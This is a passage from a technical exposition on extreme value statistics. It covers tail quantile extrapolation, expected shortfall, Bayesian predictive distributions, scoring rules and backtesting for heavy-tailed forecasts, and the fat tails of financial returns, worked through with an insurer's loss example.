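When σ = ξu, this is Weissman's formula again. Otherwise, far into the tail, it gives about σ/(ξu) times Weissman's estimate. If the insurer's fit gave the same ξ but a σ of 10 million instead of 6.67 million, the 1-in-10,000 loss would be 940 million. The generalized Pareto formula also works when ξ is negative, and at ξ = 0 it becomes u + σ log(k/(np)).

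When a large claim is still open, the insurer knows only that its final cost will be at least the amount paid so far. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) adapts Weissman's formula to such data. It replaces k/n with an estimate of the chance of exceeding u that allows for the incomplete observations, and also corrects the estimate of ξ.

### Expected shortfall

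For α above 1, the earlier formula for the mean of the values above a threshold also gives the expected shortfall, with q as the threshold:

expected shortfall ≈ qα/(α − 1).

At α = 1.5 this is three times q, or about 1.9 billion for the insurer.

For a generalized Pareto tail, the derivation uses a property that Belzile and Davison call threshold stability. Above any higher level v, the excesses again follow a generalized Pareto distribution, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). When ξ is below 1, their mean is that scale divided by 1 − ξ. Taking v = q and adding q gives

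expected shortfall = (q + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ),

which equals qα/(α − 1) when σ = ξu.

The insurer's 95 percent interval for α was 1.08 to 1.92. The table gives the loss and the shortfall at several probabilities, with the ranges that this interval implies. (The calculations use the unrounded ends, 1.084 and 1.916.)

| Chance of exceeding | Loss | Range | Expected shortfall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
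| 1 in 100 | 29 million | 23 to 44 million | 88 million | 48 to 568 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 136 million | 77 to 369 million | 407 million | 161 million to 4.75 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 630 million | 256 million to 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | 0.54 to 40 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.9 billion | 0.85 to 26 billion | 8.8 billion | 1.8 to 330 billion |

### Why the ranges are so wide

Taking logarithms of Weissman's formula gives

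log q = log u + ξ log(k/(np)).

The error in log q is therefore the error in ξ multiplied by log(k/(np)), apart from a small error in the threshold's exceedance probability. For the 1-in-10,000 loss this multiplier is log 500, or 6.2, so an error of 0.1 in ξ changes the estimated loss by a factor of 1.86. For the 1-in-100 loss the multiplier is 1.6. That is why the upper end of the range is about twice the lower end in the first row of the table and 30 times the lower end in the last.

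The range also depends on how the forecaster builds the interval. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) treats the estimate of ξ as normally distributed, then divides and multiplies q by e^(1.96ξ log(k/(np))/√k) to get the endpoints. For the 1-in-10,000 loss, this gives 200 million to 2.0 billion. The exact gamma interval for α gives 245 million to 2.7 billion. All these ranges assume an exact Pareto tail above the threshold.

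*Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* gives the large-sample variances of σ and ξ and their covariance, which is negative, so their errors partly cancel. Even so, if the insurer also estimates σ, the standard error of log q at the 1-in-10,000 level rises from 0.59 to about 1.0.

Expected shortfall has a second source of error, the multiple α/(α − 1). It is 2.1 at one end of the insurer's interval for α and 12.9 at the other. At the 1-in-10,000 level, the loss varies by a factor of 12 and the multiple by a factor of 6, so the shortfall varies by a factor of 74. The upper end of 40 billion also depends on the choice of a 95 percent interval, since a 99 percent interval for α starts at 0.95 and makes the upper end for the shortfall infinite.

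A forecaster can instead describe the losses beyond q by their median, which is 2^(1/α) times q and equals the 1-in-20,000 loss. For the insurer, this median is 1.0 billion, with a range of 0.37 to 5.9 billion. It is finite at every α, but it doesn't measure how bad the worst half of those losses can be, so it can't replace the shortfall for someone who has to pay them in full.

### How far beyond the data to go

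Weissman's estimate converges to the true level only if log(k/(np))/√k tends to zero as the sample grows. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* describes this condition as a limit for extrapolation. For the insurer's 1-in-10,000 loss, the ratio is 0.88, far from negligible.

The condition is more useful for finding how far a forecaster can extrapolate within a given error. Suppose the insurer wants a 95 percent interval that extends no more than a factor of 2 either side of the estimate. With k = 50 and ξ = 2/3, the extrapolation factor can be at most 43, which corresponds to the 1-in-850 loss and is inside the range of the data. With ten times as many losses and 500 exceedances, the limit is about the 1-in-2.8-million loss, because the logarithm of the permitted factor grows in proportion to √k.

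That second figure offers little reassurance because it covers only sampling error. In a large sample, the bias from a varying L usually limits accuracy more. The Burr distribution used earlier to show the threshold trade-off has α = 1.5, and its true 1-in-10,000 level is 458. In a sample of 1,000 with k = 50, the threshold is typically about 5.3 and the Hill estimate of α about 1.27, so Weissman's formula gives about 700. With the true α, the formula gives 331, which is too low because L keeps rising beyond the threshold.

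With the true α, the estimate would be at most 29 percent too low, however small p was. The error from the bias in α grows as the forecaster extrapolates further, because the bias is multiplied by the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. This bias makes the estimate 52 percent too high at the 1-in-10,000 level and 2.6 times too high at the 1-in-a-million level.

Since the errors have opposite signs, Allouche and his co-authors try to make them cancel. They keep the threshold at the top k observations but estimate ξ from a smaller number, k′. With d standing for the extrapolation factor and ρ for the second-order parameter, their choice for the Hill estimator is

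k′ = k [(−ρ/(1 − ρ)) log d/(1 − d^ρ)]^(1/ρ).

In the Burr example, ρ is −1/2 and k′ rounds down to 10. The typical estimate of α is then 1.40, and the 1-in-10,000 level is about 446, within 3 percent of the true value. But ten observations give an imprecise estimate of ξ, so the standard error of log q doubles from 0.7 to 1.4. At k = 50, the reduction in bias does not justify this increase. The method is more useful when starting from a larger k, where the ordinary estimate is much more biased.

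Allouche and colleagues compared eight estimators on samples of 500 from 48 fat-tailed models, at the 1-in-500 and 1-in-1,000 levels. Their own estimator was the most accurate in 30 of the 94 settings where at least one estimator gave acceptable results, and Weissman's original was the most accurate in 8. They left out the Burr distribution with ξ = 1 because every estimator had failed on it in preliminary trials. An estimator failed if its average squared relative error was 1 or more, which is no better than forecasting a loss of zero every time. This measure penalises underestimates less than overestimates, since an estimate three times too high scores 4 and one three times too low scores 0.44. Although these levels lie barely beyond the data, a sample of 500 was not enough to estimate them for the Burr distribution with ξ = 1.

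Smith and Weissman (1987), in *Large deviations of tail estimators based on the Pareto approximation*, derived conditions under which the relative error of the fitted tail goes to zero as the threshold and the target level rise together. They presented their results as a "warning against the automatic extrapolation" of such estimates. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* finds that the error of Weissman's formula behaves the same way for all fat tails. For some tails that are not fat, the formula can even be more accurate than an estimator designed for lighter tails.

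The French electricity company EDF extrapolates river flows, temperatures and wind speeds to decide how strong its structures should be. *Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation* describes a way to estimate, from the largest observations, how far one can extrapolate before the error exceeds a chosen maximum. For the flow of the Rhône, this range was "greatly limited". The method is for tails with a Gumbel limit, so an insurer with fat-tailed losses can't use it directly, but deciding how much error is tolerable before extrapolating is good practice for any tail.

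All of these methods need an assumption about the unobserved part of the tail. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) calls it an "act of faith" that the mathematics of regular variation applies in practice, and treats alarmingly wide intervals far into the tail as intrinsic to the problem. Engelke and colleagues make the same point about flexible machine-learning models, which fit well where data are dense but behave arbitrarily where there are none. Extreme value theory fills that gap with a fairly mild assumption, which is a good reason to prefer a fitted tail to an arbitrary curve, but does not make an estimate of the 1-in-a-million loss from 1,000 observations believable.

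### The largest of the next m losses

An insurer planning for the coming years may care more about the worst loss it will face in that time than about the 1-in-10,000 loss. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, suggest that the distribution of the largest value over a period may be more instructive than a very extreme quantile.

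If the next m losses are independent, the probability (1 − S(x))^m from the derivation of the Fréchet limit is close, for small S(x), to

P(max ≤ x) ≈ exp(−mS(x)).

The formula is exact if the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. If large losses cluster, as when one storm damages many insured buildings, the formula overstates the chance of a very large maximum.

To find the median, set mS(x) equal to log 2, or 0.693. For the insurer and m = 1,000 this means

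50 (x/10 million)^(-1.5) = 0.693,

so x is 10 million times 72.1^(2/3), or about 173 million. The largest of the next 1,000 losses is as likely to be above that figure as below it. Any other percentile r of the maximum comes from Weissman's formula with p = −(log r)/m. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 65 million and 983 million, so even someone who knew α exactly could forecast the maximum only to within a factor of 15.

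The median is a better summary than the mean here. The mean of the maximum is 364 million, more than twice the median, and the maximum has only a one-in-five chance of exceeding it. The mean is also much more sensitive to α. Across the insurer's interval for α, the median runs from 93 to 517 million, while the mean runs from 143 million to 4.6 billion. At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite but the median is still finite. The most informative forecast gives several percentiles, or the chances of exceeding the amounts that matter to the insurer, such as its capital.

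A sample maximum is also a less reliable guide to a quantile than people tend to assume. As in the earlier example with 1,000 draws, the largest of m losses has a 37 percent chance of falling below the 1-in-m level. Allouche and colleagues applied their eight estimators to 371 Belgian car insurance claims of at least 1.2 million euros from 1998 to 2001, and got estimates of the 1-in-371 level ranging from 7.1 to 11.8 million. They prefer their own estimate of 8.3 million, partly because it is close to the largest claim, 7.9 million.

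That argument is weak because, if the true level were 7.1 million and ξ were the corresponding 0.25, the largest of 371 claims would exceed 7.9 million about 48 percent of the time. The data are stronger evidence against Weissman's original estimate of 11.8 million, under which the maximum would be as low as 7.9 million only about 4 percent of the time.

### Averaging over the uncertainty in α

The forecasts so far use a single estimate of α, which understates the chance of very large losses even when the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. At α = 1.5, the chance that a loss to the insurer exceeds 10 billion is 1.6 in a million. At α = 1.2 it is 12.6 in a million, and at α = 1.8 it is 0.2 in a million. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the chance is the average of those two figures, 6.4 in a million, which is four times the figure for α = 1.5.

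A Bayesian predictive distribution takes this average over all plausible values of α. Let T be the sum of log(X/u) over the k exceedances, which is 33.3 for the insurer. Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*, starts from the standard vague prior, proportional to 1/α. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a gamma distribution for α, with density proportional to α^(k-1)e^(-αT). Averaging (x/u)^(-α) over that distribution gives

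P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + log(x/u)/T)^(-k).

The predictive 1-in-10,000 loss is 824 million, compared with 630 million from the single estimate. The gap is much larger further into the tail. The table shows the chance that the largest of the insurer's next 1,000 losses exceeds various amounts.

| Amount | Using α = 1.5 | Averaging over α |
|---|---|---|
| 173 million | 50% | 52% |
| 1 billion | 4.9% | 7.2% |
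| 10 billion | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| 100 billion | 0.005% | 0.025% |

The median of the maximum rises only slightly, from 173 million to about 179 million, while the 95th percentile rises from 983 million to about 1.3 billion.

People who dislike priors can justify the correction by how often losses exceed the forecast. Johnston shows that with 50 exponential or Pareto observations, later observations exceed the estimated 1-in-100 level 1.22 times per 100 on average instead of once. They exceed the predictive level exactly once per 100 on average, whatever the true parameter. For the insurer, who extrapolates by a factor of 500, losses would exceed the estimated 1-in-10,000 level about once in 7,000 on average. *An Intuitive Curve-Fit Approach to Probability-Preserving Prediction of Extremes* (2014) finds the same fault in fitted generalized Pareto distributions. When the true ξ is 0, about half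 of the samples give a negative estimate, which implies an upper bound that later observations easily exceed.

The insurer's predictive 1-in-a-million loss is 31 billion. Over a million future losses, the expected number above that level is one, but the chance that there are none is 63 percent, compared with 37 percent if α were known. Most of the expected exceedances come from the possibility that α is low, which would produce many of them. Northrop and his co-authors similarly found that the predictive N-year level can be well above the median of the largest value in N years when the parameters are very uncertain. The expected number of exceedances can therefore mislead, which is another reason to report the distribution of the maximum.

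The predictive distribution has no finite mean or expected shortfall, however many exceedances the forecaster has, because its tail shrinks like a power of log x, which is slower than any power of x. For the insurer, this is true even though the posterior probability that α is 1 or less is only 0.4 percent. A prior that excludes those values doesn't help, because α/(α − 1) still has an infinite average if values just above 1 remain possible. An insurer that needs a finite expected loss has to cap the loss or justify a stronger restriction on α.

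Theory supports predictive forecasts when there are many exceedances. *Empirical Bayes inference for the block maxima method* (2022) proves that the predictive distribution of a future block maximum approaches the true one as the number and size of the blocks grow. *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction* (2023) provides similar guarantees for exceedances of a threshold and for credible intervals around extreme quantiles. With few exceedances, the prior can matter a lot. *Probability-Matching Predictors for Extreme Extremes* (2013) warns that the prior may strongly influence predictions well outside the data when knowledge of the tail parameter is vague. For the insurer, with 50 exceedances, replacing the prior 1/α with a uniform one lowers the predicted chance of a loss above 100 billion by 22 percent. With ten exceedances and the same estimate of α, the reduction would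 be 58 percent.

An informative prior for ξ can narrow the forecast considerably. *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) used a prior that the Environment Agency had derived from estimates at individual sites, with a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.034. This prior shortened the 95 percent interval for the 10,000-year sea level by 2.5 metres. The gain depends on the sites having similar tails. An insurer could do the same with estimates from comparable lines of business, but if its own line had an unusually fat tail, the prior would pull the estimate of ξ too low.

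Averaging over α corrects for uncertainty about the parameter but doesn't correct the error from fitting a Pareto tail to data that don't have one. Johnston also simulated 50 years of data with 100 observations a year, fitted the tail to the 50 largest, and counted how often the next 100 years exceeded the predicted 100-year level. The average should have been 1. It was 0.95 for a Student t with two degrees of freedom, 0.53 for a lognormal with σ = 1, and 0.25 for an exponential, so the predicted levels were much too high for the last two. Fitting only the five largest observations raised the averages to 0.98 for the lognormal and 0.95 for the exponential.

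## Checking forecasts of heavy-tailed quantities

Johnston could simulate as many future losses as the check required, but a real forecaster has only the losses that occur after making the forecast, and few of them are extreme. The standard method is to apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and average the penalties over many cases. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they believe. Under a fat tail, the expected penalty can be infinite, and even when it is finite, it can be almost the same for forecasts with very different tails.

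### Which scores work at which α

In the table, y is the outcome, x is a forecast of its mean, q is a forecast of the level that y exceeds with probability p, and π is a forecast of the chance that y exceeds u. F and f are the forecast distribution function and density. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not.

| Score | Penalty | What it rewards | Expected penalty is finite for | Expected gap between two forecasts is finite for |
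|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | the right mean | α above 2 | α above 1 |
| Quantile score | pq + max(y − q, 0) | the right extreme quantile | α above 1 | any α |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz | probability close to the outcome | α above 1 | α above 1/2 |
| Logarithmic score | −log f(y) | high density at the outcome | any α | any α |
| Brier score | (π − 1{y > u})² | the right chance of exceeding u | any α | any α |

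Expected squared error is finite only if the outcome has finite variance, and the expected CRPS is finite only if the outcome has a finite mean (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019, *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*). Ranking two forecasts requires less, because it depends only on the difference between their penalties. For squared error, the difference for forecasts a and b is (a − b)(a + b − 2y), where y is the outcome, and its expectation is finite whenever the mean of y is finite. But the average difference converges no faster than the sample mean.

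The quantile score works much better. It is the cost of holding capital q at p per unit, plus any loss that the capital doesn't cover. However large the loss, the scores for two values of q never differ by more than the distance between those values, so one catastrophe can't determine the ranking.

The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the event "the outcome is at most z" over every level z. When the outcome is very large, every forecast receives a penalty roughly equal to the outcome, so the expected penalty is infinite if the outcome's mean is infinite. Most of this penalty cancels in the difference between two forecasts' scores, provided that the forecasts' tails also have α above 1/2.

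Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a Pareto forecast of the ratio y/u is −log α + (α + 1) log(y/u), and log(y/u) has a finite mean at every α. The penalty for an exponential forecast grows linearly with y, so the expected penalty is infinite if the true mean of y is infinite. This is reasonable, since such a forecast badly understates the tail.

### Two forecasts that scores can hardly separate

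Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and minimum 1. Forecaster A reports exactly that. Forecaster B mixes in one part in a thousand of a Pareto with α = 1.5:

S(x) = 0.999x^(-3) + 0.001x^(-1.5).

The chance of exceeding 10 is 1 in 1,000 under A and 1 in 970 under B. For 100, the chances are 1 in a million and 1 in 500,000, and for 1,000 they are 1 in a billion and 1 in 31 million. B's heavier component dominates at high enough levels, so B has a tail parameter of 1.5 and infinite variance. Yet A's expected advantage in the logarithmic score is only about 0.0000015 per outcome, and it would take nearly five million outcomes for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

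Brehmer and Strokorb prove that every proper score has this weakness. A proper score can't favor A on average when outcomes come from B's distribution. But 99.9 percent of B's distribution is A's, so B can't do much worse than A on outcomes from A's distribution, because gains on the remaining 0.1 percent could not make up a large loss. If λ is the share of the heavier component, the expected gap between their scores is at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed number, which is 0.31 for the logarithmic score in this example. As λ approaches zero, so does the gap, but B's tail parameter stays at 1.5.

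For a related reason, no score can reward forecasters for reporting the correct α directly. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that using several scores together doesn't avoid the problem. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning for machine-learning models that predict whole distributions.

The theorem shows that every proper score fails to separate some pairs of forecasts, but many pairs are easy to separate. If outcomes follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the correct forecast's expected advantage over a pure Pareto forecast with α = 3 reaches twice its standard error after about 40 outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that α is often used only to extrapolate to an extreme quantile or expected shortfall, which are easier to score.

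Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, propose scoring only the k largest observations. They divide these by the threshold and compare the results with the Pareto tail each forecast implies. As the sample grows and the threshold rises, the forecast with the right α gets the best average score. The logarithmic score works at every α, but their guarantee for the CRPS requires α above 1, and their normal approximation for its error requires α above 2.

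With the logarithmic score, the best α is exactly the Hill estimate, so this method has the same problems with sampling error and the choice of threshold. For the insurer's 50 losses above 10 million, forecasts of α = 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 get average penalties of 1.284, 1.261 and 1.279. The gap between the first two is smaller than its standard error of 0.028. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated outcomes with α = 1 and tried four candidate values. With 1,000 observations, the correct value showed no clear tendency to score best. With 100,000, it nearly always did for a Fréchet distribution, but only at high thresholds for a Burr distribution. In the example of A and B, an α near 3 would score best even if B were right, unless the threshold were close to 100.

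### Why scoring only the disasters rewards exaggeration

After a disaster, people tend to ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

A simulation of 10,000 outcomes illustrates what goes wrong. Each outcome was drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that changed from case to case. The "perfect" forecaster knew the current mean, the "unconditional" forecaster always reported the long-run distribution, and the "extremist" added 2.5 to the current mean.

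| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. If only outcomes above r count, the best strategy is to put no probability below r, because false alarms go unpenalized. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even calibrated forecasts look too low when evaluators select cases by outcome. Evaluators can avoid this bias by selecting cases by forecast, such as every case in which the forecaster gave a disaster at least a 10 percent chance.

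The threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column avoids the problem by restricting the levels, not the cases:

∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, with z running from r to infinity.

Every case contributes to the score, so a forecaster who puts too much probability above r is penalized when the outcome doesn't exceed r. A similar version of the logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log f(y) when y exceeds r and −log F(r) when it doesn't, and it works at any α. A forecaster who suspects an infinite mean can instead keep the CRPS but stop its integral at some upper level c. The penalty then can't exceed c − r and the score stays proper, but it ignores the shape of the forecast beyond c.

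Concentrating on the tail also discards data. Lerch and colleagues compared a normal distribution with a Student t with five degrees of freedom. When the threshold was far out in the tail, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score detected the difference much more often than tests based on tail-weighted scores. Weighted scores are therefore most useful when the forecaster cares only about errors in the tail.

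The newest large application of threshold-weighted scoring is to weather records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems with the leading European physics-based forecast over land in 2022, using each place's record for the month as the threshold. For heat two days ahead, the AI system WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based forecast's threshold-weighted score by 20.8 percent. About 99 percent of that improvement came from cases in which no record was broken. When a record was broken, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3.1 percent worse than the physics-based forecast's.

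Systems with better tail scores could still give inaccurate probabilities. For heat more than two local standard deviations beyond the record, the physics-based system's average forecast probability was 8.3 times the observed frequency. The four AI systems scored better, but two of them gave average probabilities more than twice the observed frequency, and the other two gave about two-thirds of it. Only 28 observations went that far beyond the record, and neighboring ones may belong to the same heatwave. Temperature and wind are not fat-tailed, but forecasts of losses can also score well while giving wrong probabilities.

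### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues therefore check the probabilities directly. A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 10 percent happen 10 percent of the time, and so on. Calibration over the whole range doesn't imply calibration for extremes, so they define tail calibration by two conditions that must hold as the threshold t rises:

- Occurrence: outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts imply.
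- Severity: when an outcome y exceeds t, the forecast probability of a smaller exceedance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

To check occurrence, a forecaster adds up the forecast probabilities of exceeding a threshold t and compares the total with the number of exceedances. To check severity under a Pareto tail, the forecaster calculates 1 − (y/t)^(-α) for each loss y above t, which is the forecast probability that a loss above t is no larger than y. With α = 1.5 and t = 10 million, a loss of 40 million gives 0.875. If most losses above t give values near 1, the forecast tail is too thin.

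Both conditions are necessary. In an example from Allen and colleagues, each loss is exponential, but its expected size varies from case to case, which gives losses overall a fat tail. A forecaster knows how the expected size varies but not its current value, and each time reports an exponential distribution with an expected size drawn at random. Over many cases, the forecast probabilities match the frequencies at every level. But extreme losses mostly occur when the true expected size is large, while the reported one is usually ordinary, so nearly every extreme loss falls at the far end of the reported distribution. Reporting the overall fat-tailed distribution every time would satisfy both conditions.

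Tail calibration is defined in the limit of high thresholds, so finite data can't establish it, just as they can't establish regular variation. Checking for it can still show which way a forecast is wrong at the thresholds that matter. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests adding a measure of tail miscalibration to the score that a model minimizes during training.

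### Backtesting an extreme quantile

To backtest an extreme quantile, a forecaster counts how often later outcomes exceed it. If the 1-in-1,000 level is correct and outcomes are independent, 1,000 outcomes produce one exceedance on average, and there is a 37 percent chance of none. The table shows how much a forecaster can learn from the count.

| Exceedances in 1,000 outcomes | Level correct | True chance of exceedance twice as high | True chance five times as high |
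|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 61% | 72% | 26% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 14% | 74% |

With 1,000 outcomes, a test that rejects the level after four or more exceedances has a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but it misses a doubled risk six times out of seven. With 10,000 outcomes, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would detect a doubled risk 84 percent of the time. No count from 1,000 outcomes can show that a level is too high, because zero exceedances would not be unusual if the level were correct. The probability of seeing none falls to 5 percent only after about 3,000 outcomes.

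The forecaster can also backtest the 1-in-100 level, which should be exceeded about ten times in 1,000 outcomes. This is a better test of the fitted tail where data exist, but it doesn't test the extrapolation beyond the data. Exceedance counts at any level are less reliable when losses cluster.

A correct number of exceedances doesn't show that a forecast is useful. Someone who sets an absurdly high level on 999 days and a level of zero on the last day will have one exceedance in 1,000 days. The quantile score penalizes this forecast because it penalizes unnecessarily high levels.

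### Why expected shortfall is harder to check

No score can correctly rank forecasts of expected shortfall on their own. A simple version of expected shortfall is the mean of the worst half of outcomes. This mean is 10 if the loss is always 10, and also if the loss is 20 with probability 1/4 and otherwise zero. If a fair coin decides which of these two distributions the loss comes from, the worst half consists of the 20s, which have probability 1/8, and enough of the 10s to make up the rest, so its mean is 12.5. The expected penalty for any report under this mixture is the average of its expected penalties under the two distributions, so a score that made 10 the best report for both would also make 10 the best report for the mixture, where the correct value is 12.5.

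Brehmer and Strokorb explain that scoring expected shortfall jointly with the extreme quantile gets around this. But only outcomes beyond the quantile provide information about how bad such outcomes are, and at the 1-in-1,000 level, 1,000 outcomes include about one of them. When α is below 2, the average of those observations also converges slowly.

A correct forecast of expected shortfall will usually look too pessimistic, because most losses beyond the quantile are smaller than the expected shortfall: 81 percent of them at α = 1.5 and 91 percent at α = 1.13. A risk manager would be wrong to lower the forecast after a few ordinary exceedances. Checking the severity condition is safer, because it compares the whole distribution of exceedances with the forecast and works even when the mean is infinite.

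### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended losses

In many forecasting contests, participants predict only whether an event will happen. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that success at such predictions says little about how well someone will do when the size of the loss matters. He compares the expected loss from events above a level K with K times the probability of exceeding K. As K rises, the ratio of the first to the second tends to 1 for thin tails and to α/(α − 1) for fat tails with α above 1, the same multiple derived earlier for the mean of the exceedances.

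Probability and expected payoff can move in opposite directions. Taleb considers a lognormal whose mean stays fixed while σ grows. At σ = 1, the chance of exceeding the mean is 31 percent, and outcomes above the mean contribute 69 percent of the mean's value. At σ = 3, the chance falls to 7 percent, but the contribution rises to 93 percent. A trader can therefore reasonably think the market will probably rise and still bet on a fall, if the fall would be much larger. Taleb also describes how Morgan Stanley prepared for a real-estate "collapse" in 2007 with positions that would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily from a severe one.

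The Brier score can't detect this problem. Each forecast's penalty lies between 0 and 1, so the average settles quickly however heavy the quantity's tail is. But the profit or loss from an open-ended exposure has the same kind of tail as the quantity itself.

The mean is the area under the survival function, and a finite list of threshold questions can trace out that function only up to the highest threshold. Suppose an insurer covers losses above 10 million and the highest question is about 100 million. The answers would not show how far losses exceed 100 million, yet the part of losses above that level accounts for 32 percent of the expected cost at α = 1.5 and 74 percent at α = 1.13.

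Taleb and colleagues later called the use of yes-or-no forecasts for tail risks the "superforecasting" masquerade. The name refers to Philip Tetlock's research, which uses tournaments to find people unusually good at estimating the probabilities of world events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the program was never meant to build survival functions for extreme events. They consider improving probability estimates and raising awareness of systemic risk complementary. Taleb's side responded in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) by asking for proof that better estimates help decision-makers, for example that refining 15 percent to 17 percent makes a practical difference.

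Whether a small correction to a forecast is worth making depends on the stakes. If a precaution would prevent a fixed loss, correcting the estimated probability of that loss from 15 to 17 percent changes the decision only when the precaution costs between 15 and 17 percent of the loss. If every cost from zero up to the full loss is equally likely, the average gain from the correction is 0.02 percent of the loss, or $200,000 per decision when $1 billion is at stake. That can easily exceed the cost of a better forecast.

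When a loss is open-ended, errors about its size can affect the expected cost much more than errors about its probability. Lowering α from 1.2 to 1.1 nearly doubles the mean of the losses above a threshold, while raising the probability from 15 to 17 percent raises the expected cost by only 13 percent. Tetlock and colleagues are right that knowledge of both probability and size is useful, since the expected cost depends on both. But a tournament record is evidence of skill only at estimating the probability, and Taleb's objection applies whenever someone treats it as evidence of skill at estimating the size as well.

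### Warnings that change the outcome

All of these checks assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Taleb and colleagues point out that a forecast that leads people to act can't be judged by its later accuracy. Their example is Anthony Fauci's warning in June 2020 that verified coronavirus infections in the United States could reach 100,000 a day. They read it as a statement of what could happen without action, so a lower number would not have shown it was wrong.

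Someone who exaggerates can use the same defense, because they can credit their warning for any disaster that doesn't happen. Forecasters can guard against this by publishing two forecasts, one for what will happen if people act and one for what will happen if they don't, and by defining what counts as acting. Evaluators can then score the forecast whose condition came true. If people acted, evaluators can't score the no-action forecast directly, but they can check its assumptions, such as the growth rate before anyone responded, and compare it with what happened in similar places that took no action.

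## Finance: market and operational losses

Financial markets produce far more data than wars, epidemics or hurricanes do. Researchers have estimated α for stock returns from millions of observations, and most find a value near 3. Banks also lose money through fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. Records of these operational losses are much shorter, and estimates of α for these losses are often below 1.

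A return is the relative change in a price over a period such as a day. It can be positive or negative, but the methods described so far apply to quantities that can't fall below zero. The usual solution is to reverse the sign of every return and keep only the positive results, which are the sizes of the losses. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) does this and applies the Hill estimator to the largest 7 percent of the losses. An investor who has bet on a falling price would keep the gains instead. Many studies ignore the sign and use absolute returns. This roughly doubles the data, but if gains and losses have different values of α, the extreme tail reflects only the fatter one.

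### From cotton prices to stock returns

In 1900 Louis Bachelier modeled price changes as independent draws from a normal distribution. In *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (1963), Mandelbrot rejected the normal distribution for cotton, using daily New York prices from 1900 to 1905, a daily US index from 1944 to 1958, and monthly prices from 1880 to 1940. The average squared price change did not converge as the sample grew, which Mandelbrot attributed to an infinite variance. A stable distribution with α = 1.7 closely matched the log-log plots of all three series.

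If daily changes are independent and follow a stable distribution with tail parameter α, changes over T days have the same distribution but T^(1/α) times as wide. For a month of 21 trading days, the factor is 6.0 at α = 1.7, compared with 4.6 for normally distributed changes.

Mandelbrot had only about 2,000 data points. In the late 1990s, Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues used over a million returns on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices*. The same group studied individual companies in *Scaling of the distribution of price fluctuations of individual companies*.

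| Data | Observations | α for gains | α for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, every minute, 1984–1996 | 1.2 million | 2.93 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 US companies, every 5 minutes, 1994–1995 | 40 million | 2.84 | 2.73 |
| About 16,000 US companies, daily, 1962–1996 | 35 million | 2.96 | 2.70 |

The first two rows are Hill-type estimates, and the third comes from fitting a line to the log-log plot. Daily returns on Tokyo's Nikkei index and Hong Kong's Hang Seng gave estimates of 3.05 and 3.03.

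The choice of threshold may explain part of the gap between 1.7 and 3. When Gopikrishnan and colleagues fitted only S&P returns between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations, they got 1.6 for gains and 1.7 for losses, close to the value for cotton. A sample of 2,000 contains few returns beyond 3 standard deviations. Cotton may also have had a fatter tail.

An estimate of α above 2 doesn't by itself rule out a stable distribution. Mandelbrot pointed out that when α is above about 1.5, the log-log plot of a stable distribution is steeper at first than it is farther out in the tail. For α = 1.7, the Hill estimate is typically 2.06 when computed from the largest 1 in 56 draws, and 1.75 from the largest 1 in 360. But the S&P estimates are near 3 for returns between 3 and 50 standard deviations, where a stable distribution with α = 1.7 would give a much lower value. The standard deviation of S&P returns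 also grows like √T for intervals T longer than about 20 minutes, not like T^(1/1.7).

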